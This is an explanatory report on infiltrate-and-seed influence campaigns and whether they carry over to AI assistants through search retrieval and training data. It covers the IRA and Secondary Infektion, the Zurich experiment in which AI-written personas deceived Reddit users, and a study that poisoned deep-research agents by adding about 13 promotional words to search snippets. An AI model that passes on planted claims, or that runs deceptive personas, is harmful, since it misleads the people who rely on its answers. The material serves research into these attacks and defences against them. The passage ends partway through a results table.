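# Infiltrate-and-seed misinformation campaigns: does the method transfer to AI assistants' search results and training data?

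## What are infiltrate-and-seed campaigns, and what do AI assistants read?

An infiltrate-and-seed campaign uses false identities to plant a claim in an existing community, then leaves the real members to spread it. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a long-running Reddit forum about supplements and experimental pharmacology, described a variant aimed at AI chatbots. They said companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts, and they banned new posts on both subjects (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

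Infiltrate-and-seed campaigns are a type of influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Advertising and open political campaigning are also coordinated attempts to persuade, but they lack this concealment. Both intelligence agencies and troll farms, which employ people to post under fake names, run influence operations. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes how Russian military intelligence combined hacking, social media activity, articles that fake personas placed in mainstream outlets, and leaks through a third party in 2016.

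In an infiltrate-and-seed campaign, infiltration means joining a community under a false identity and gaining standing there before pushing any message. Seeding means placing a claim where others will find and repeat it. An organic spreader is a real person who passes on the planted claim without knowing where it came from. Operators try to recruit organic spreaders without their noticing, because a claim from a familiar forum member does not look like propaganda, and the member who repeats it is not lying.

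Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is false content spread by someone who knows it is false. The same claim can be disinformation when the operator posts it and misinformation when an organic spreader who believes it repeats it. Nimmo and Hutchins complain that writers on political interference often use "disinformation", "malinformation", "influence operations" and several other terms interchangeably. But an influence operation need not spread false content. For example, a supplement seller can plant a true claim about its product under a false name.

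### Two routes from the web to an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Assistants built on such models, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, take in text from the web both during training, months before a user asks a question, and while preparing an answer.

The first of these is retrieval, in which an assistant searches the web or a document store and reads the results before answering. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system fetches documents that match the user's question, adds their text to the prompt (the text that the model receives as input), and asks the model to base its answer on them. Reading these pages does not change the model, and their text stays in the prompt only for as long as the conversation lasts. A deep-research agent runs many such searches for one question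 and writes a cited report from the results.

This route has a very large audience. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have about 2.5 billion monthly users, and its AI Mode has about 1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

A planted comment's reach can be described in terms of exposure, citation and mention. Exposure means that the search returns the comment to the system, citation means that the answer cites the comment's page, and mention means that the planted claim or name appears in the answer. These are separate events, since an assistant can repeat a claim without citing the page it came from, or cite a page for something else. Many of the figures in circulation count only citations, so they don't directly measure exposure or mention.

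The sources that AI assistants retrieve can change within days. The tracking firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers averaged 0.52% from 14 August 2026, down 86.4% from the stable period just before, which implies an earlier share of about 3.8%. In *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物*, 久遠 (2026) reported that Google's AI answers also cited Reddit less, though the fall was less steep. The cause is unclear. Southern (2026) found in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that the usual explanation does not fully account for ChatGPT's drop. ChatGPT could still cite Reddit heavily. For one question that Mohanadasan (2026) examined in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, it targeted a single subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums), which received six of the answer's eight citations. The search window was 3,650 days,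 or about ten years, so a comment did not have to be new to be eligible.

Something similar had happened a year earlier. mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a page written for marketers, relays figures from the firm Semrush: ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of responses in early August 2025 and in around 10% by mid-September. Semrush measured the share of responses that cited Reddit, while Promptwatch measured shares of all citations, so their figures are not comparable. The page concludes that Reddit "lost the credit but kept the influence". That may be right, but the citation figures cannot establish it.

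Retrieval is also reversible. If moderators delete a planted comment, or the site blocks the assistant's crawler, later searches stop returning the comment once the search index is updated. The claim can remain in the results if other pages have already copied it, because, as Sadeddine and colleagues note, an assistant may cite any page that cites the original.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Developers crawl much of this text from the web and then filter it. Each passage slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. This produces a base model, and fine-tuning, a later round of training on selected examples, turns it into an assistant. All this happens months before the public uses the model, so a comment posted today cannot alter the training of a model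 already in service. It can only affect the training of a later model, and only if it gets into the corpus and past the filters.

Deleting a web page has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. The model can reproduce the content without a search, and no link shows the user where it came from. Sadeddine and colleagues make this point about personal data, which a model may reveal even after the person has withdrawn it from the web. They reprint a 2023 example in which a user told a GPT model to repeat one word forever, and after some hundred repetitions it printed a stranger's phone and fax numbers. Researchers are investigating ways to edit single items out of a trained model, but that is much harder than deleting a comment. Outsiders also have difficulty checking what a model was trained on, since developers do not usually publish full details of their training corpora.

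The phone number is evidence only that a model can store a string of text and output it under odd conditions. A campaign also needs the planted claim to come up when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question, despite everything else the corpus contains on the same subject.

### Why forum text matters to both

User-generated content is text that ordinary visitors can add to a site, such as Reddit comments or Wikipedia edits. It appeals to campaign operators because they do not have to own a website or persuade an editor. Reddit is the most discussed case, partly because of its size (more than 27 billion posts and comments) and partly because AI companies get its text in several ways.

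Search ranking is the oldest of these paths. An assistant that searches the web depends on what the search engine returns, and forum threads have ranked well for years. In 2024 "Reddit" was the sixth-most searched word on Google in the United States, according to Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman (Fortune, 2024). Presumably many of the people who searched for it wanted a forum thread rather than a company's page.

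AI companies also license content. In January 2024 Reddit signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, but did not name the customers. A month later it announced a deal with Google, which press reports put at about $60 million a year. Hamilton, in *Reddit strikes $60 million deal allowing Google to train AI models*, reported that Google may use Reddit's posts both to train its models and to improve products such as search. In May 2024 OpenAI made an agreement that brings Reddit content into ChatGPT and, as Quartz (2026) notes, also allows the company to train on it. Both deals therefore serve retrieval as well as pretraining, unlike the licensing that Sadeddine and colleagues describe, which is a solution for training that leaves retrieval out. The method of delivery also suits both uses. According to mythos.one, Reddit's stock-market filing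 describes continuous access through a data interface plus quarterly transfers, and the continuous access is presumably more useful for answering questions about recent events.

Web crawls are the remaining path. Developers build many training corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some run their own crawlers. Reddit has been trying to block crawlers since mid-2024. Willison (2024) recorded that from around 25 June of that year, the site's robots.txt, the file in which a website sets rules for automated visitors, barred all crawlers, although Google's testing tool appeared to receive a different version. 404 Media reported in *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* that Bing, DuckDuckGo and others had stopped returning full Reddit results.

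A robots.txt file cannot physically block scrapers, and Reddit has sued over unlicensed scraping. A Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss its suit against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content to sell to the AI search firm Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. In another case, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a federal judge found Anthropic, the developer of Claude, bound by Reddit's user agreement, and that Anthropic failed to keep the dispute out of state court. Neither ruling decides whether the scraping was unlawful.

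### The state of licensing in late 2026

On their stated terms, the January 2024 contracts expire between January 2026 and January 2027, and Reddit has announced no renewals. Reddit was discussing a new contract with Google by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Its executives suggested a price that would rise as the site became more important to AI answers, a proposal that CJR, the journalism review, also describes. Investors had expected a deal by the summer. When Reddit reported its second-quarter results without a new licence, its shares fell 21%, their largest drop ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

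The supply has not stopped, however. Reddit's revenue other than advertising, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% from a year earlier. According to a Reddit filing cited by mythos.one, the company had $62.4 million in contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, mostly from long-term licences, and expected $30.5 million of it in 2027.

On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become a "primarily logged-in" site, after two decades in which almost anyone could read almost all of it without an account. Huffman gave scraping as one reason, writing that the "vast majority" of unauthorised access comes through logged-out pages. He also wrote that Reddit would continue to license its data, on terms that let it decide what buyers may do with the data and how they present it (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20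 years*). The first tests are to take place outside the United States. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still be able to see the linked post without logging in (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

The login screen probably does little to stop people from planting text, because commenting on Reddit already required an account and the company says it will not ask for real names. The new rule restricts who can copy the forum, but a licensed feed can still include planted comments that nobody has caught. The journalist Casey Newton, whose analysis Newsroom America summarises, expects AI answers to depend more on licensed data as sites restrict access. If he is right, the few large forums with licences will make up more of what assistants read, and a comment planted in one of them will be more useful to whoever planted it.

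### When the reader is a model

Influence operators developed their methods for people. Nimmo and Hutchins divide online operations into ten phases, a scheme they "optimized" for "human-on-human operations", in which both the source and the target are human. One can also apply it to attacks by machines on machines. They count any attempt to interact with outsiders as engagement, whether or not it works. Their example of failed engagement is Spamouflage, a Chinese network whose posts typically drew no response from anyone outside the operation. With a human audience, a post that nobody takes up has little or no further effect.

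The social method relies on organic spreaders, who forward what they read to friends. AI assistants don't do this, so the organic spreader has no obvious counterpart among them. But an assistant can find a post through search without anyone sharing it, so even a comment that every human ignored can enter an answer. This can happen again for each person who asks a similar question.

It is unclear which of the earlier steps still help when the target is an assistant, and whether the answer differs between retrieval and pretraining. Standing in the community might not help against a system that receives only text, or it might help a great deal if it affects which comments moderators leave up and which threads rank highly. Repetition by real members might be unnecessary for retrieval but still useful for pretraining, because it would put more copies of the claim into the corpus.

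## How do campaigns get a community to spread their material, and how well does it work?

An operator who wants real people to pass on planted material has roughly five things to do:

1. Study the community: learn what its members care about, how they write and whom they listen to.
2. Build a credible identity: set up an account, or a whole organisation, that looks as if it belongs there.
3. Take part until accepted: post, reply and share like any other member until people follow the account or recognise it.
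4. Plant material that fits: publish the claim in a form that agrees with what members already believe.
5. Let members spread it: leave the sharing to organic spreaders.

Steps 2 and 3 make up infiltration, and step 4 is seeding. Operators do not always follow this order, and some leave steps out.

Investigators divide up the same work in other ways. Nimmo and Hutchins divide it into ten phases, which they call the Online Operations Kill Chain. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack so that defenders can find the earliest one they can interrupt. RICHDATA, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likens a disinformation campaign to digital marketing with malicious intent.

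| Step | Kill chain phase | RICHDATA stage |
|---|---|---|
| Study the community | Gathering information | Reconnaissance |
| Build a credible identity | Acquiring assets, disguising assets | Infrastructure (personas, accounts, groups) |
| Take part until accepted | None of its own; partly targeted engagement | None of its own; partly infrastructure and trolling |
| Plant material that fits | Targeted engagement | Content and its deployment |
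| Let members spread it | None | Amplification |

The frameworks differ on where an operation starts. CSET puts reconnaissance first, as most kill chains do. Nimmo and Hutchins put it third, because anyone scouting a social network has probably already acquired an email address, a phone number and some accounts, and disguised them. The difference matters to platforms because they may be able to catch a batch of fake accounts before they post anything.

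The two frameworks also disagree about where an operation ends. In RICHDATA's last stage, the operation changes people's minds or gets them to act. Nimmo and Hutchins include only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and their last phase covers operators' efforts to survive a takedown. An operation can therefore complete their kill chain without persuading anybody. Neither framework has a separate stage for gradually gaining a community's acceptance, which is the focus of much of the academic research on real operations.

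### The Internet Research Agency and Black Lives Matter

The best-documented attempt at all five steps was by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts before and after the 2016 US presidential election. According to US Justice Department findings relayed by Nimmo and Hutchins, IRA staff recorded the size of American social media groups, how often new posts appeared and how many responses an average post drew.

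Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) came across part of this operation by accident and describe it in *Acting the Part*. They had been collecting tweets about shootings in the United States in 2016 to study how the two sides of the Black Lives Matter debate framed events. In November 2017 Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 IRA accounts, and the researchers recognised several of the names. Twitter had removed the accounts and their posts from public view, but the researchers already had copies.

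They then mapped who retweeted whom. From 58.8 million tweets containing words such as "gunman" or "shooting", they kept the 248,719 that also mentioned Black Lives Matter, Blue Lives Matter or All Lives Matter. They dropped accounts with fewer than two retweets, given or received, which left a network of 22,020 accounts and 58,698 retweets. An algorithm that groups accounts by the flow of retweets between them put 91.7% of the accounts into two camps. The left-leaning camp mostly supported Black Lives Matter and the right-leaning one mostly opposed it.

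The network contained 29 IRA accounts, 22 on the left and 7 on the right. Two of them were among the ten most retweeted accounts in the left-leaning camp, and the more successful of these drew 692 retweets from 614 accounts. Six of the 29 drew none. Together the IRA accounts received 1,960 retweets, about 3.3% of the total, and their material very rarely crossed between the camps. Arif and colleagues warn against reading the 22-to-7 split as evidence that the IRA favored the left, since Twitter's list was incomplete and their data covered only part of the debate. They also make no claim about how much the accounts influenced anyone.

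Their close reading of the accounts shows that some posed as individuals, either Black activists from cities such as Chicago or white conservatives from Texas and other southern states. Others posed as local news services or grassroots political groups. The operators repeated the same personas on Facebook and Tumblr so that a suspicious reader who searched for one would find it there too. One IRA website listed a Twitter persona among its writers and gave her a career history that included an internship at a local NBC station.

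Much of what these accounts posted was harmless. The left-leaning personas celebrated Black History Month, promoted Black-owned businesses and circulated notices about missing people. The right-leaning ones marked Thanksgiving and Pearl Harbor Day and honoured veterans. Accounts in the same camp chatted with and retweeted one another, so they looked like a circle of friends. Such posts got the accounts accepted, but contained little for a fact-checker to check or a moderator to remove.

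The personas mixed political material in with this. Left-leaning personas shared stories about police shootings, many from established outlets such as *The New York Times* and some from the IRA's own sites, and took a fiercely anti-police line. Right-leaning personas presented Black Lives Matter as a movement that hated the police, so the IRA's left-leaning accounts fit the caricature that its right-leaning accounts denounced. Both sets attacked the mainstream media.

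Arif and colleagues describe one fabrication, in which an IRA persona posted clips that supposedly showed a New York police officer sexually assaulting a Black teenager. The clips went viral, but other users began to debunk them. The IRA published an article on its website disputing the corrections, and the persona eventually apologised in character, blaming anger, drugs and an anonymous tip. The episode shows that the operators tried to protect an identity they had spent a lot of time building, and that the community they had entered did some fact-checking.

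### Who spread whose material?

The IRA often passed on material that community members had written, although the fifth step suggests that the operator writes it and the members spread it. *Engaging with others*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tracks how the agency's English-language accounts interacted with outsiders on Twitter between 2015 and 2017, and identifies three periods.

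In the introductory period, the accounts replied to outsiders. These replies made up about 15% of the average political account's early output and fell below 5% over its first thousand tweets. In the growth period that followed, which lasted until about August 2016, roughly half of the accounts' posts were original and half were retweets of outsiders. Their average follower counts rose throughout, but the medians were flatter, which suggests that a minority of accounts gained most of the followers.

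In the autumn of 2016 the accounts switched almost entirely to retweeting people outside the operation. These retweets made up more than 90% of posts from mid-September for the right-wing accounts and from early October for the left-wing ones. This continued until May 2017, by which time they had amplified more than 100,000 outside accounts. Most of these were fairly small, lacked Twitter's verification badge and shared the politics of the persona that retweeted them.

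So at what looks like the peak of the campaign, the IRA was spreading the members' own material. The study explains this as an attempt to raise the prominence of real people who were already saying useful things. That is plausible, and it would have taken little effort, since a real partisan writes better partisan material than an employee in St Petersburg and doesn't need a cover story. But the study infers this from timing and targets, because the data doesn't include the operators' instructions.

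Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, collected 2,057,747 replies that real users sent to IRA accounts between May 2009 and October 2018, nearly half of them in 2017. They grouped the repliers into communities of people who mostly answered the same few accounts. The ten largest communities held 92% of the users. Of the users in those ten, four right-wing communities made up 47.5%, a left-wing one 16.5%, a Russian-language one 15.2% and one concerned with Black American issues 14%. The IRA's accounts for fake local news, joke hashtags and dieting advice attracted only about 2% each.

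People mostly replied to personas like themselves. Freelon and Lokot estimated users' politics from the well-known accounts they followed, and the average leaned right in all four right-wing communities and left in the left-wing and Black ones. In two of the right-wing communities, one IRA account received 85.5% of the replies. Much of the material that drew replies vilified the other side, and some of it was plainly false.

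Some of the two million replies may have been jeers rather than endorsements, and Freelon and Lokot did not sort them by tone. Still, identity seems to have mattered a great deal. The match in politics is what we would expect if the groups the personas imitated had accepted them, and the dieting accounts' poor results suggest that regular posting was not enough.

### Unwitting collaborators

Starbird, Arif and Wilson argue in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* that an influence operation is joint work. Some participants are paid and follow orders, some are activists with their own reasons for pushing the same message, and some don't know the operation exists. Researchers and journalists tend to picture paid trolls and automated bots on one side and an audience on the other. The paper argues that this picture is wrong, and that people think of manipulation as "something done to human crowds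 rather than something human crowds do".

The idea that planted material should fit what people already know or suspect is much older than social media. Starbird and colleagues draw on Ladislav Bittman, a former practitioner of Soviet-bloc disinformation who defected in 1968 and wrote about journalists as "unwitting agents". An anonymous tip that promised a scoop, or confirmed what a reporter already suspected, could get a false story into print without the reporter knowing who was behind it. Bittman also held that a campaign needs to build its distortions around a core of plausible, checkable truth.

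Starbird and colleagues show that the IRA relied heavily on impersonating activists to spread its material. About 300 accounts posing as Black activists or white conservatives produced around a third of the agency's English-language tweets but received 85% of its English-language retweets, some 18.5 million. The operators also courted particular people, retweeting one influential member of a conservative network called PJNET more than 1,140 times. That person followed at least seven IRA accounts in return. In a few cases, IRA employees worked directly with American activists to organise street protests.

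But the IRA did not create these communities. Its first tweets about Black Lives Matter came about 18 months after the movement began, and PJNET, which had its own tools for coordinated posting, also appears to predate the IRA's arrival. Starbird and colleagues call the communities unwitting hosts.

In their second case, it is even harder to tell the operators from the audience. The White Helmets are a volunteer rescue group that worked in rebel-held parts of Syria and filmed the results of air strikes by the Syrian government and its Russian allies. A long online campaign accused the group of terrorism and of staging attacks. On Twitter, the group's critics outnumbered its supporters by about 40% and produced roughly three times as much material. Most of the core accounts seem to have belonged to sincere activists who devoted a lot of their own time. A few prominent ones appeared to be agents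 of governments or other groups, and Russian state media gave some of the critics airtime, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone directed the campaign as a whole.

Besides forwarding posts to their friends, organic spreaders changed what strangers found when they searched the web for the White Helmets, and this effect outlasted any single post. Starbird and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such a search was likely to turn up an overwhelming amount of hostile material. They described this as filling a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists, so that whatever people have published dominates the search results.

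If they are right, it is hard to say what an operation achieved, because many of its helpers would have said similar things without it. Members of the research team themselves doubted whether an operation was manipulation at all when it amplified progressive messages they agreed with.

### Reach and persuasion

The figures so far measure reach, which is how many people received, answered or passed on the material. Showing persuasion, a change in what people believe or do, requires different evidence. Retweets don't show it, because someone who retweets an attack on an opponent probably disliked that opponent already.

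Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, come closest to supplying it for the 2016 election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. It questioned them in several waves between April and the end of October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these people followed had made in the eight months before the election, and looked for tweets by accounts that Twitter later linked to foreign governments. They could see which tweets might have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read.

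In terms of reach, the fifth step worked as intended for the IRA. Eady and colleagues estimate that its tweets appeared in the feeds of about 32 million Americans. Hardly anyone needed to follow an IRA account to see them, because most of the tweets reached respondents through retweets by ordinary users they followed. By election day, such retweets made up 75 to 80% of the total.

But 1% of respondents received 70% of the IRA tweets that appeared in respondents' feeds, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 IRA tweets a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained no IRA tweets.

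To look for persuasion, Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the vote. They asked about ideology and eight policy issues, such as tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. They also asked where Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton stood on the same questions, to see whether people had come to think the candidates were further apart. People with more IRA tweets in their feeds did not change more than others in any consistent direction. The estimated relationships averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation, both close to zero. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the data also rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find one.

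The result for votes is less precise. The central estimate is a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they give as his closest win, but his margin in Michigan was smaller, at about 0.2 points. The interval alone therefore does not rule out a shift among Twitter users as large as the margins that decided the election. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the tweets affected nobody else, and Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people, even a 0.78-point shift among Twitter users would be only about 0.16 points across the electorate.

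An earlier paper, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), combined surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in late 2017 with data on IRA accounts. It also found no evidence that interacting with the accounts substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviours. The people most likely to interact were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics and like-minded networks. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls may have failed to sow discord because they mostly interacted with people who were already highly polarised.

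That study covers only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many IRA accounts, so it cannot settle what happened in 2016. Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that users changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets after IRA bots contacted them. The finding is correlational, and a change in how people tweet does not show a change in how they vote.

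None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Eady and colleagues can adjust for what stays constant about a person, but not for everything that might both lead someone towards IRA material and change their opinions. They also don't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic emails. Still, the null result fits research on ordinary campaigning. Political scientists have found that even well-targeted advertisements barely change how people vote, so a handful of tweets a day from strangers would be unlikely to do much better.

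The IRA may have had aims other than changing votes. Some scholars and journalists think many information operations mainly aim to spread confusion and distrust. Eady and colleagues say the campaign's largest effect may have come from Americans believing it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. The agency's operators seem to have understood this. After losing about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the 2018 midterms, they announced that those accounts were only a small part of an operation that had already decided the result. Nimmo and Hutchins report that the claim was ridiculed.

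The effects measured in the IRA studies also come from partisan material sent to partisans on subjects about which they already held firm views. Readers of a claim about an unfamiliar supplement have far weaker prior opinions, and the claim has less competition. The studies provide no evidence on whether such claims persuade people.

### Secondary Infektion

Another Russian operation, Secondary Infektion, skipped the middle of the method. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) at the network analysis firm Graphika traced at least 2,500 items that the operation posted between 2014 and early 2020, in seven languages and on more than 300 platforms. At the time, nobody had identified the organisation behind it. It usually posted forged letters or screenshots that appeared to expose scandals between Western governments. The researchers found about 250 such images,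 nearly all of them suspected forgeries.

Its operators typically opened an account, posted one story and abandoned the account, all in under an hour. This made them hard to trace, since one exposed account led to nothing else, but it also meant that nobody got to know or follow them. Nimmo and colleagues remark that it would be hard to imagine a less viral strategy, and almost none of the posts achieved measurable engagement.

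Nimmo and Hutchins distinguish targeted engagement, in which operators try to put material in front of a chosen audience, from indiscriminate engagement, which they call "post and pray". Much of Secondary Infektion was indiscriminate. Its operators once posted an article about European politics on a forum for people interested in Pakistan's civil service.

They sometimes chose better places to post, but the results were no better. On one morning in January 2017, a single account posted the same article to seven popular subreddits, and other accounts posted in German anti-migrant groups on Facebook. Many subreddits automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were new and had no karma, the score Reddit users earn when others vote for their contributions. When posts got through, readers often mocked them or called the author a Russian troll. So an account's standing mattered even before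 anyone read its posts, because the forum's software used it to decide what to publish.

The material was also poor, so the missing identities don't explain the whole failure. Forgers misspelled the names of the officials they impersonated, and supposedly American writers used stilted English. Between 2014 and 2016 the operators also ran a few lasting personas, including a Russian-language blogger who produced at least 226 posts and, unlike the single-use accounts, drew readers' comments. This is only weak evidence that persistence helped, because the blogger also had an engaging style and wrote in what was probably the operators' native language.

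Some stories did spread somewhat organically. One, based on a forged letter, was that Ukraine was lobbying Washington to get its president, Petro Poroshenko, the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke repeated the claim, a writer for a Canadian conspiracy site turned it into an article, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik then picked it up in English, Italian and Turkish. The Italian version did not mention that the letter was forged. In a case like this, a few receptive publishers could spread a story in place of a community.

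The operation had one real success. In October 2019 it posted apparently genuine documents about US-UK trade talks, first on Reddit and then elsewhere. They attracted little notice until someone emailed them to activists and the Labour Party. The party's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, presented them to the press shortly before the general election, and they received wide coverage. Years of forum posts had not achieved this, and the difference was that these documents appeared to be authentic and reached a well-placed recipient.

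### AI personas

The IRA's approach took a lot of labour. US prosecutors said the agency had 80 full-time employees posing as Americans, and former workers and the accounts' behaviour suggest that they improvised a lot. They had to know which television programmes Americans were watching and reply when other users challenged their claims. Secondary Infektion's operators avoided most of that work and had almost no audience. Generative AI weakens this trade-off between labour and audience, because a language model can keep up many personas in fluent English with little human labour.

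Operators adopted AI gradually. In 2020 the IRA ran a false news outlet called PeaceData, whose invented editors had AI-generated portraits. Nimmo and Hutchins describe how these editors recruited and paid real freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for, and asked them to share the articles with their own contacts. The journalists thus both wrote the material and spread it organically. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation built around a false think tank. An invented institution can serve the same purpose as an invented activist, since readers may consider a policy paper when they would ignore an unknown account.

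The most direct test of AI personas inside a real community took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling the members. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Members were furious when the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish.

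The result contrasts sharply with the null findings on the IRA, but the studies measured different things. People who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, and a delta records only what a person says in the thread, not whether the new opinion lasts. The comments were also replies tailored to one person's stated view, whereas most IRA tweets appeared uninvited in a crowded feed. The experiment did not test whether members would repeat the arguments elsewhere. It does suggest that an AI can maintain an identity and participate well enough to get a hearing in a forum with active moderators.

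In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder and colleagues extend the idea to whole populations of such accounts. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adjust to the responses they get. A swarm could enter many communities at once and create a false appearance of consensus. They also warn that its output could end up in the training data of later models. The article is a forecast by a large group of researchers and includes no real-world measurement of a swarm changing opinion.

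How far the forecast holds depends partly on what limited the earlier campaigns. If they were short of labour, automated personas would solve that. But the IRA had enough accounts to reach tens of millions of people, and most of its material still went to a small group of committed partisans who needed little persuading. More personas of the same kind would mostly reach the same people. A swarm would have to find undecided people and talk to them one at a time, as the Zurich accounts did.

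## Can one planted comment change an assistant's answer?

One planted comment can change an assistant's answer in simulations. Researchers at Cornell Tech added about 13 words promoting an invented name to the search result for a single web page, usually a forum thread. Three AI research agents then included the name in 22 to 37% of their reports. The simulated attacker needed only a page that the agents were already likely to find, and didn't need standing in a community or real users to spread the claim.

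### From question to report

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, divide the work of a deep-research agent into four stages. Suppose a user asks which dating app is best for divorced men over 50:

1. Planning: a language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each.
2. Retrieval: a search engine returns a list of results for each query. Each result has a title, an address and a snippet, the short extract that appears under a link. The agent may stop at the snippets or fetch whole pages.
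3. Evidence integration: the model picks out passages that seem useful and saves them as notes, along with their addresses.
4. Report generation: the model writes a long answer from the notes and cites the addresses.

The agent repeats the first three stages, sometimes running hundreds of searches, and what it reads in one round affects the queries it writes in the next. So an outsider can't know exactly what it will search for, even if they know the user's question.

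A forum comment enters at the retrieval stage. If the search snippet includes the comment, it may be a large part of what the agent sees of that page. If the agent fetches the whole thread, it sees the comment alongside everything else in it. Either way, once the comment is in the agent's notes, it can reach the report, with a link to a discussion written mostly by real people.

Earlier experiments attacked simpler systems, which search a fixed collection of documents once per question. In the best known, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five texts per target question to a database of millions, and 90% of the time the model gave the answer they had chosen. A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

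These experiments assume that the attacker can write to the database. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but getting a search engine to return it is much harder. The Cornell Tech study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), avoided this problem by looking at pages that search engines already return and that anyone can add to.

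### The same pages keep coming back

The Cornell team wrote 230 questions on 199 topics, had a language model reword them, and sampled 11 groups containing 176 questions. These covered subjects such as cancelling an internet contract, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrency and muscle-building supplements. The team chose topics where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the questions are not typical of everything people ask.

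The researchers put the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which searched Google through the same commercial service. User-generated pages made up 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of these pages were on Reddit.

That alone would not help an attacker much if every question led to different threads. So Zhang and colleagues also measured recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. If a topic has 11 questions and a thread comes up for three of them, the thread's recurrence is 3/11, or about 0.27. In the product-comparison topic, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions, a recurrence of 1.

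For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. STORM, which searches most widely, had 163 such pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so one comment on a shared page could reach both. STORM found 48 such pages for the questions about leaving the internet provider Comcast but only one for weight-loss supplements, where established health sites probably fill the results.

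### Thirteen words in a snippet

The researchers placed software between each agent and its search service, and posted nothing online. For each topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up again, the software added a sentence of about 13 words to the end of its snippet; otherwise it changed nothing. The sentence promoted a made-up product or business, so the agent could hardly have got the name from anywhere else.

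The chance that a report mentions the invented name has two parts, one for runs in which the agent received the planted text and one for runs in which it didn't. The second part was zero, since the name never appeared without exposure. That leaves:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

The last term is the chance of a mention in runs where exposure occurred. For Co-STORM, exposure occurred in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those produced a mention, so the overall rate was about 31% (0.606 × 0.506).

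| Agent | Exposure | Citation (all runs) | Mention given exposure | Mention (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
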